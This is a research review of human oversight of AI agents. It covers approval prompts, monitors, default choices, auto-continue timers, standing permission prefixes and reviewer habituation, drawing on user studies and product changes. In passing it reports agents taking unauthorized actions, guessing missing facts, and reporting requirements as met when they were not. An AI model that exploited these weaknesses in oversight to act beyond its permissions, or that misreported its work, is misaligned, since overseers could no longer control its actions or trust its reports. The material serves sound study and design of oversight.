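The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small models, blocking both violations and unknowns cut runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues propose letting software block clear violations and sending unknowns to a person, with the missing evidence pointed out.

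Some violations don't appear in the record of a single task. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when a user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday afternoon when the user has an ordinary meeting on Tuesday morning, but offers Wednesday afternoon when that morning appointment is a confidential interview. Both afternoons are free in both cases, so neither offer breaks a rule. Only comparing the two cases shows that the private reason influenced the answer.

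They prove that no monitor that sees only a single run can catch this without false alarms. Each of the two runs is compliant on its own, so a monitor that never flags a compliant run can't flag either of them. Nine language models approved almost all such actions when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw the two runs together. A user approving one meeting invitation would be in the same position as the models when they saw one action at a time.

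### Faster reviews and false confidence

A better layout can make people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a *trace*, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

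In the first study, participants found the trace long and tiresome and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated one. Only half of the participants whose agent did this noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a trace. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two formats. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable.

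In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this layout with the original one. Each participant judged two correct answers and two wrong ones with each layout. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new layout and 271 with the old. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new layout and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each layout, so the whole difference in accuracy came from two fewer rejections of correct answers with the new layout.

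When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new layout and 3.6 with the old. The interval for this difference barely excludes zero, and there were 11 judgments per layout, so the effect needs a larger test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements raised confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

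Two other studies had more encouraging results. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' work, such as where an error had occurred. A visual trace raised their accuracy from 76% to 95% and cut the average time from about 100 seconds to 44. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among eight people, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. But participants in both studies were looking for particular facts they knew were in the record. A person deciding whether to approve an action has to work out which facts matter and notice if one is missing.

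### Whether people would catch a wrong summary

Hossain and colleagues raise the main objection to their own design: a consequence statement is a new thing for people to trust. Instead of reconstructing what happened from a log, a reviewer can read one statement in the ledger and stop, even if the monitor has missed the step that makes the action forbidden.

The study's figures give a rough idea of how many mistakes the ledger could afford. Let *q* be the share of violations that the statement fails to reveal, and *w* the share of those that reviewers approve. The unsafe approval rate would then be

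(1 − *q*) × 24.2% + *q* × *w*.

For this to stay below the log's 32.5%, *q* × (*w* − 24.2%) must be less than 8.3%. If reviewers approved every violation that the statement did not reveal, the ledger would lose its advantage once *q* reached 11%. If they approved only 55% of those violations, as they did with the conventional prompt, the limit would be 27%. In testing, the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations, or 10.8%. With incomplete records, it missed 36% of cumulative violations, which is over both limits, although missing records would make the log less useful too.

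Nobody has measured *w* for approval screens. In the closest experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. Some people could consult the full article, others saw three relevant passages from it, and others read an AI-written explanation.

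| Supporting material | Answers accepted (70% were correct) | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 45.8 s |
| Relevant passages | 64.7% | 33.0 s |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 25.4 s |

People with the explanations were the fastest, but they caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. The explanations made them trust the system that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the others trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were more one-sided than the ledger's statements. A reviewer who reads only the ledger's statement is closer to the people who read explanations, but opening the linked events brings the reviewer closer to those who read passages.

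How a summary presents doubt may also matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to exam questions that they mostly couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. The reported rates imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, 58% when shown an argument in favor and 47% when shown arguments on both sides. With only 25 people in each group, these differences are tentative, but they suggest that a consequence statement should include any reason to doubt it.

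The ledger's links are useful only if people follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. People will probably pay more attention to evidence shown beside the statement than to evidence they have to click a button to see.

Hossain and colleagues propose an experiment in which some reviewers see deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. The tool call and the log would need to stay the same for everyone. Some reviewers would get a correct summary, others would get one that is false or omits the crucial step, and a comparison group would get only the log. If reviewers with a bad summary approved many more violations than the comparison group, the objection would be right. Recording who opened the linked events would show whether reviewers checked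 the summary at all, and asking how confident they were would test whether the ledger has the same problem as the green check marks.

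## Options, defaults and standing permissions

A user who understands exactly what an agent plans to do can still answer only with the choices on the screen. Their wording, their order, what happens if the user doesn't answer, and any "recommended" label influence the user before the user has weighed any option on its merits. In many agents, the model decides several of these things.

### Options that share an assumption

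Suppose a user is about to travel and asks an agent to get the client files off a laptop. The agent asks, "Where should I upload the client files?" and offers three options:

- Google Drive (recommended): fastest, and you have enough space
- Dropbox: easiest to share with colleagues
- OneDrive: works well with your documents

Suppose a user asks an agent to get some files off a laptop, and the agent offers a choice of three online storage services. The user's contract with a client forbids storing the files online, and the office server already has a full copy, so the agent should delete the files from the laptop. Because the list draws attention to the differences between the services, a careful user might compare their security, pick the safest, and break the contract. The agent needs no bad motive to write such a list. It took "get the files off" to mean "move them somewhere else" and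 asked only where to move them, because that was the part it was still unsure of.

A free-text "Other" option would let the user type "Don't upload them, just delete them". That helps people who have already noticed the assumption, but a survey experiment suggests that many others will choose from the list. Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. When people answered in their own words, about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. When other people heard those four as a list and were invited to name a different problem if they preferred, 60% chose one of the four. A user with client files at stake has more reason to type an answer than a poll respondent does, so a smaller share would probably stay within an agent's list.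 But both tend to take a list as a guide to what kind of answer is wanted.

Choosing "Other" also does not change the original question. In Claude Code, the model receives the typed text as the answer to "Where should I upload the client files?" Anthropic also lets developers give users a way to dismiss the whole question and type a general reply, which Claude receives in place of any answers. This suits users who reject the question, but again only if they have seen what is wrong with it.

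The agent would do better to state the assumption first: "I plan to upload the files to an online service and then delete them from the laptop. Is that all right?" The user could then refuse the upload without having to think of the alternative.

### Order and recommendations

Being listed first gives an option a small advantage. Officials in Ohio rotate the order of candidates' names from precinct to precinct, which lets researchers compare votes for the same candidate in different positions. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, found that candidates did about 2.5 percentage points better on average when their names came first. The effect was stronger in races that voters knew little about. A user choosing between three unfamiliar database tools is in a similar position.

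Agents can list the option they prefer first and label it. In some coding agents, the model gives the number of its preferred option and the interface adds "(Recommended)". Claude can also attach a picture to an option if the developer turns this feature on. According to Anthropic, Claude does this where a visual comparison helps, such as a choice between layouts, so the model decides when the user sees a picture.

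A recommendation is often useful, because the agent may have just read 50 files that the user hasn't opened. But the user can't tell from the label "Recommended" whether an option is the cheapest, the quickest for the agent to carry out, or the most common in the model's training data. In the laptop example, if the agent gives a short reason ("fastest, and you have enough space"), the user can at least see that it didn't consider the contract.

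### What cookie notices reveal about refusal

Some of the best evidence on how the layout of choices changes consent comes from studies of cookie notices. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) varied the notices that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) used a browser extension to show 40 people consent pop-ups in eight designs as they browsed. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2020) tested a highlighted "select all" button on 150 university students.

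| Design of the notice | Effect | Equivalent on an approval screen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal button moved off the first page | Acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points (Nouwens and colleagues) | "Approve" and "More options", with "Refuse" on the next page |
| Separate choices on the first page | Acceptance fell by 8 to 20 points (Nouwens and colleagues) | A separate box for each recipient |
| Boxes ticked in advance | About 30% of mobile and 10% of desktop visitors allowed every third party, compared with under 0.1% when the boxes were empty (Utz and colleagues) | A form with the partners' list already selected |
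| Highlighted "select all" button | People accepted more purposes, recalled their choice less accurately and regretted it more often (Machuletz and Böhme) | A bright "Approve all" above a list of changes |

The gap between ticked and empty boxes is very large, but it doesn't measure what visitors wanted. Allowing everything took one click when the boxes were already ticked and a click for each box when they were empty. Some people in each group just wanted the notice to go away. Still, the result shows that a host can't treat a pre-ticked box as evidence of a decision, and European law doesn't accept one as consent.

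Later experiments have been less consistent. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) tested preselection, visual emphasis and obstacles to refusal on 228 people. Most agreed to every request whether or not the design steered them. This may be a ceiling effect, since a design can't raise acceptance much if nearly everyone already accepts. The researchers then reversed the designs to favor privacy and tested them on 255 new participants. This time, preselection and obstacles changed what people chose.

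A much larger French experiment, *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024), compared six designs among 3,947 people. Highlighting the refusal button had a substantial effect, and the designs continued to influence people's answers to neutral notices shown afterward. If the same is true of agents' approval screens, a screen that steers users could also affect how they respond to the next few neutral ones.

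These results support splitting a request into parts that the user can refuse separately. If Dana and the partners' list have separate boxes, the user can send the report to Dana alone. But Machuletz and Böhme found no significant difference between notices with one purpose and notices with three, so splitting won't always make people more selective. Faced with 40 boxes for 40 files, people would probably look for "Approve all".

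Even when an agent's interface gives approval and refusal equal buttons, refusing often creates more work after the click. A user who approves is done, while one who refuses may have to explain why and then read a second request when the agent tries another approach.

### How strong defaults are

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. On average, making an option the default increased how often people ended up with it by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of that size means that roughly 65% end up with an option when it is the default and 35% when the other option is.

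Most of the studies found that defaults worked, but several found no significant effect and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer decisions than on environmental ones. They also had a stronger effect when people saw them as advice from whoever had set them, or as the status quo.

Both conditions are common with agents. An agent that presents a filled-in form after spending 20 minutes on a task appears to be giving advice. If it has already drafted the email with the partners' list in the copy field, keeping the list feels like making no change.

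The average is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a study of a default that worked. In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed a broader set of experiments on how the presentation of choices affects behavior. After they corrected for selective publication, almost no average effect remained, though the results varied enough that some of the techniques probably work. The size of the effect on an approval screen will depend on the decision, so a developer will have to measure it.

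### The 60-second timer

In July 2026, Anthropic briefly changed how Claude Code handled unanswered clarifying questions. Claude had previously waited for the user to answer. In version 2.1.198, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates to July 1, it carried on after 60 seconds without an answer.

Most of the details come from the developer Olaf Alders, who examined the program's code, and are reported in nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) ("AFK" means "away from keyboard"). When the time ran out, the tool told the model that the user might be away and that it should "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the question looked like any other. If the user had answered only part of a longer question, the tool submitted those answers and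 the model guessed the rest.

The timer did not apply to permission prompts, so the article's headline overstates what happened to most users. But some users had turned those prompts off or approved commands such as "deploy" in advance. For them, a question like "Staging or production?" could be their last chance to influence what the agent did.

Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the timer, and at first users could turn it off only with an undocumented setting they shared in a bug report. Aleksey Nogin filed the report on July 2, and it drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. One blogger complained in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* that the timer was too short.

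Within about two days of the bug report, Anthropic reversed the change in version 2.1.200. According to the release notes, questions "no longer auto-continue by default" and users can turn on a timeout themselves. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, explains that the timeout setting now defaults to "never" and that Claude Code reads it only from the user's own settings. A project's shared settings can't turn the timer on for everyone working on it.

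Tsukuboshi also writes that Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the dialog when time runs out. Alders instead reports an instruction to use "best judgment", perhaps because the two accounts describe different versions. The results may often be the same. If the agent lists its preferred option first and the dialog starts with that option selected, a user who doesn't respond gets the agent's preference under either rule.

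Later in July, Thariq, the developer who had made the change, explained it on the forum Hacker News. He said that people were giving models longer jobs as the models became more capable, and that he had received many reports of questions unexpectedly holding those jobs up. Colleagues at Anthropic had liked the timer. He apologized and said that the feature should have been optional from the start and listed in the release notes. "I did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate," he wrote, using the tool's internal name, but he recognized that some users had come to rely on it as one.

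Many of the people who replied to Thariq had left an agent to work for hours and come back to find that it had stopped at an early question, which was the problem he was trying to solve. One thought that the models were good enough to choose for themselves and let the user correct them later. Others described problems with the timer. One user looked up the answer in product documentation on a second screen, then turned back to find that Claude had continued without it. Another pointed out that the agent might meanwhile overwrite work that nobody had saved elsewhere.

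Thariq's remark about the safety gate helps explain the dispute. The tool's builder saw it as a way to collect preferences, while some users relied on it to make the agent stop. Both uses look the same on the screen. One person in the discussion noted that the tool handles authorization, missing information and taste, and argued that a single timeout policy shouldn't cover all three.

### Timers in other agents

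OpenAI's Codex has a comparable timer. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Codex App Server* listed three events that could clear a question before the user answered: the start, completion or interruption of a turn, which is one round of the agent's work. None was a time limit. By the end of July, according to Mercer (2026), OpenAI's documentation described an optional field, `autoResolutionMs`, that sets a time after which the host may resolve the question itself. Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* is a column that the software company Aident publishes under a pen name.

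In Codex, the agent can write the question, the options and the deadline, because the model fills in the deadline field when it asks the question. Mercer reports that on July 31 OpenAI still had an open request for a setting to disable the timer. Users can tell Codex never to include the field, but the model may not always comply. A small program that deletes the field before the question reaches the host is more reliable.

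When the Codex agent needs an approval, however, the server pauses the turn until the client responds, according to OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness*. So in both companies' products, the timers applied to questions but not to formal permission prompts. OpenClaw, another agent system, lets an approval wait only ten minutes, but this limit is part of a fixed time budget that the model can't override.

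A timer in the code editor Cursor had a more serious fault. In June 2026, a user reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that the question panel could expire while someone was typing a custom answer, deleting the text. Cursor's staff replied that recent versions no longer had the timer. The user then left three questions open: one untouched, one with an option selected, and one with a few words typed under "Other". All three timed out. Typing an answer takes longer than clicking one, so a deadline hurts users who choose "Other" the most, which is a further weakness of that option as a remedy.

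Each time, Cursor sent the agent the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", although the user hadn't skipped anything. Claude Code's message at least stated that nobody had answered, which a cautious model could take as a reason to avoid risky steps. Cursor's message presented the lack of an answer as the user's decision, and anyone who later read the log would think the user had chosen to skip the questions.

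### When silence can safely mean yes

The people who wanted the timer had a good argument. A default lets work continue when the choice hardly matters, and it saves the user's attention for choices that do. Whether an agent should go ahead without an answer depends on the chance that its guess is wrong (*p*), the hours it would take to repair a wrong guess (*c*), and the hours lost by waiting (*w*). Ignoring everything except time, it should continue when

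*p* × *c* < *w*.

If an agent acts on its own guess when a timer runs out, the same timer won't suit every question. Suppose the user is asleep and will answer in eight hours, and the agent needs a name for a test folder. It has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and renaming the folder would take half an hour. The expected loss is 0.15 hours, much less than the wait, so the agent should pick a name and mention it in the morning. Now suppose the question is whether to delete a set of records that took 120 hours to compile. Even with only a 10% chance of a wrong guess, the expected loss is 12 hours, which is more than the wait, so the agent should hold off. If nobody could rebuild the records, no realistic delay would justify the risk.

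The agent is a poor judge of *p* and *c* because it often can't predict what a command will do. A host could instead sort questions by the kind of action that would follow, so the model doesn't have to estimate them. Mercer suggests a rule like this for unattended work. If the user is unavailable during research that only reads data, the agent takes the narrowest option. It stops before it writes or deletes anything, sends a message, makes a purchase or widens its permissions.

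A system can also treat the user's silence as a "no" without halting the job. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work (Anthropic, 2026). This suits an overnight task better than a timer that picks an answer, although the agent may then spend hours on a poor substitute for the step it couldn't take.

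Good defaults can also remove the need to ask. In OpenAI's illustrative example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Like a ticked box, the sandbox is a default because it determines what happens when the user does nothing. But it limits the damage a wrong decision can do, whereas a ticked box only makes a particular decision more likely.

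A default also determines whether an agent asks for approval at all. The release that turned off the timer also renamed Claude Code's "default" permission mode to "Manual". Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that on August 14 Anthropic made a different mode, "auto mode", the default for new sessions on most plans. In this mode, an automated classifier decides many of the requests that a person would otherwise see. If defaults work here as they do elsewhere, many users will hand over those decisions without considering whether to.

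### How far a yes extends

When Codex asks to run a command, three of the client's five possible answers let it run. The client can approve the command once, approve it for the rest of the session, or approve it and grant a new standing permission. These options differ greatly in what they allow, but their buttons may look alike.

When Codex drafts the rule itself, it proposes a "prefix", the opening words that later commands must match. OpenAI's *Rules* advises users to review the prefix carefully before they accept it. Suppose Codex wants to run `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The user might see any of these prefixes:

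| Saved prefix | What later runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | Viewing that proposal |
| `gh pr view` | Viewing any proposal the account can open |
| `gh pr` | Also closing proposals and merging them into the project |
| `gh` | Also deleting whole projects, if the account has permission |

The screen shows the same harmless action in all four cases. Each shorter prefix looks simpler than the one above it but covers more commands. A user who judges the rule by the command that prompted it will find all four acceptable.

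OpenAI's Codex checks each command in a simple chain separately and applies the strictest result, so permission for a harmless command doesn't extend to a destructive one attached to it. Someone who writes a rule by hand can also list commands it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these when it loads the rule. Similar examples would help on the approval screen, because most people would learn more from "This would also allow `gh repo delete`" than from the prefix.

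Where a rule is stored also affects how widely it applies. When a user adds a command to the allow list in Codex's terminal interface, Codex saves it in the user's personal settings, which apply beyond the current project. A permission that made sense for a throwaway experiment can therefore still apply when the agent works on the company's main product.

Other approvals extend further than they appear to. OpenAI groups simultaneous network requests, so one approval can release several requests to the same destination. In Claude Code, users can install "mods", small extensions that Claude sometimes writes itself. Since November 2026, Anthropic has let a mod's own tool calls run without a permission prompt, even if the user has set a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid a call still apply, as do an organization's policies. A user who approves a mod therefore also gives up some later permission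 prompts, and the approval screen needs to make that clear.

A careless yes to a single call allows one harmful action at most. A careless yes to a rule allows every harmful action that matches it until somebody removes the rule, and nobody sees those actions on an approval screen. If a rule matches *n* later calls, a share *h* of them are harmful, and the user would approve a share *u* of the harmful ones when asked, then

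harmful calls with the rule = *n* × *h*

harmful calls when asked each time = *n* × *h* × *u*.

Suppose a rule matches 200 later calls, two of which are harmful. With the rule, both harmful calls run. If the host asked each time and the user approved 55% of harmful requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with a conventional prompt, an average of 1.1 would run. At the volunteers' median of 16.3 seconds per decision, the user would spend 54 minutes answering the 200 prompts to prevent an average of 0.9 harmful calls.

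That trade-off is well worth it if the worst outcome is a deleted project, but not if it is a badly formatted file. The prefix `gh pr view` keeps *h* close to zero because viewing a proposal changes nothing, so a standing permission for it adds little risk and saves many prompts. Shortening the prefix to `gh` raises both *n* and *h*. The calculation also assumes that *u* stays at 55%. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were forbidden, and a user who has seen 150 harmless prompts in a row has little reason to read the next one as closely as participants did.

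## What repeated requests do to attention

*Habituation* is the fall in a person's attention to a prompt as they see it repeatedly. It is a reasonable response to experience. Suppose reading a command properly takes 20 seconds and one command in 500 is harmful. A user who reads them all needs almost three hours to find one harmful command. Clicking "yes" without reading is the right answer the other 499 times, so the user learns to do it and then approves the harmful command the same way.

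The agent affects how quickly this habit forms. The host's rules determine which calls need approval, but the agent chooses which calls to make, how many, and in what order. To rename 40 files, it can send 40 short commands or one script. The commands bring up 40 prompts, and few people will read the last as closely as the first. The script brings up only one prompt, but many users won't be able to tell what the script does. Order matters because coding jobs often begin with harmless steps, such as listing files and running tests, and end with steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing the result. The most important request may arrive when the user is paying the least attention, even though the agent only did the work in a sensible order.

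### Consent dialogs, phone permissions and browser warnings

People can carry the habit of clicking through dialogs from one program to another. In a field experiment published in 2010, *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software license agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, perhaps because the dialog then looked less like the ones they usually click through. Users may therefore click through an agent's approval screen automatically from the first day if it resembles a familiar permission box.

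Android users also tended to overlook or misunderstand app permissions. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android then showed users before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

But people do heed some warnings. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt published a study of more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates but only 33% of Firefox's. Firefox's warning took more clicks to dismiss, and Firefox could remember a site the user had accepted, so the same warning came back less often. The two browsers had different users, which may explain part of the gap. People clicked through about a quarter of the warnings about malware and fraudulent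 sites in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. Design and frequency can therefore make a large difference to whether people heed a warning, even if they have seen many.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on approval prompts for agents when it announced that auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, would become the default. According to the announcement, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job.

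The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people aren't reading the requests. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. The comparison with plans is also weak, because users expect to revise a plan and can easily ask for another. Product designers also can't assume that a user who keeps approving has come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

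Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer.

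| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

People also did worse as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate did not change with session length.

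Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points rather than following one person as they tired. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the command was fully random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts.

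Habituation also can't explain the whole result, because about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even early in the session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer working on a real product might be more careful.

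Anthropic was also testing its own product to support a decision about it. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer blocked in this study, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more often. The gap between 13.6% and 89.0% is too large for these weaknesses to account for easily, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary use.

With a conventional prompt, volunteers in the invoice-ledger experiment approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 86% in Anthropic's test. The tasks and people differed, and so did the mix of requests. Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests unsafe, which gave their volunteers good reason to stay suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to real use.

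### Code reviewers over seven months

Habituation may also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, written over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, with an average of 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews and 0.79 in their latest.

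An alternative explanation is that the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues argue against this partly because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which they take as a sign of less inspection, but better code would also need fewer comments. Their case against reviewers becoming more lenient with everyone is stronger, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. That comparison fits growing habituation to agents' work and improving agents equally well. Researchers would need to know how many defects the reviewers missed to separate the two.

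### When people stop the prompts altogether

Some users respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. Some of the users in Zhong and colleagues' reports of file damage knew the risk but turned the prompts off anyway to avoid answering hundreds per session.

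An extra prompt can make an agent less safe even if the user reads it carefully, because it may be the one that leads the user to turn prompts off and lose the chance to refuse later requests. A developer who measures only how often people catch harmful requests will miss this effect, because people who have turned prompts off are no longer in the data.

### Spending limited attention on fewer requests

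Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. If the user reviews all of them and catches 5% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did after many prompts, the review stops half a harmful action on average:

10 × 5% = 0.5.

Now suppose the host asks about only a few dozen actions, chosen because they look risky, and that these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the user catches 17%, as the testers did early on, the review stops

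8 × 17% ≈ 1.4.

The user has answered far fewer prompts and stopped nearly three times as many harmful actions. Even with a worse selection, reviewing a few requests stops more harmful actions than reviewing everything, as long as the selection includes more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%, of them.

But 8.6 harmful actions still run on average, so asking less often solves only a small part of the problem. The content of the prompts may matter more. With the ledger, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate, they would stop about 6 of the same 8 harmful actions. Their refusal rate would probably fall if harmful requests were rare, but the comparison suggests that prompts need to be both fewer and better.

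Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of the same trade-off. A guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person catches every harmful action until they have reviewed *C* requests, and then becomes less reliable with each further request. After *n* reviews, where *n* is greater than *C*, their reliability is

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*),

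but never less than 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches 60% of harmful actions by the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onward.

Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful actions past the guard but gives the person more to review. Turan tested different thresholds on 125 example actions for a coding agent to find the one that let the least harm through.

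| Requests before fatigue begins (*C*) | Best share of actions to send to the person | Harmful actions that still run | Harmful actions that run if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds. This result comes from a simulation, not a human study, and follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The best share of actions to review also depends on Turan's deliberately difficult examples. Turan had labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or too dangerous to run. In ordinary use, where nearly all actions are harmless, the best share would probably be much lower.

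Anthropic's data allow a rough check of the reviewer assumed in Turan's model. The modeled reviewer's reliability falls from 100% to 20%, a factor of five, while the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, a factor of about three. The declines are similar, but the testers started much lower. Turan acknowledges that assuming a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable makes the results too optimistic.

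*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the whole approach. In its experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

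One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and required approval for the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People in a third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decided when to ask | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
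| Nobody: the agent asked every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model's selection was as good as it could be, yet people blocked no more with 10 prompts than with 18. With 10, they spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't test what happens after hundreds. Some people may also have welcomed the extra actions. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

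The third group's result is harder to explain. These people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which suggests they wanted to decide case by case. Yet when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison needs repeating. But the result suggests that users who ask to see requests won't necessarily examine them.

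### When to interrupt a long task

The timing of requests also matters. Many agents run a whole task and show the user only the result, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler that chooses when to pause for a check. It compares the time a check takes with the time needed to find a mistake later, correct it and redo the steps that followed.

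In one task, an agent adds items to a shopping cart in eight steps and gets each step right 87.5% of the time. The chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or 34%. A user who checks only at the end will find a mistake about two times out of three, and may have to redo most of the task. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is 41%, so a check at the halfway point would often save work.

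Zhou and colleagues tested the scheduler with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the scheduled checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks. These checks were also 38% quicker on average, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

Almost all of the time saved came from cases where the agent made a mistake near the start, when the scheduled checks cut the total time by about 29%. The checks made little difference to the total time when the mistake came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late.

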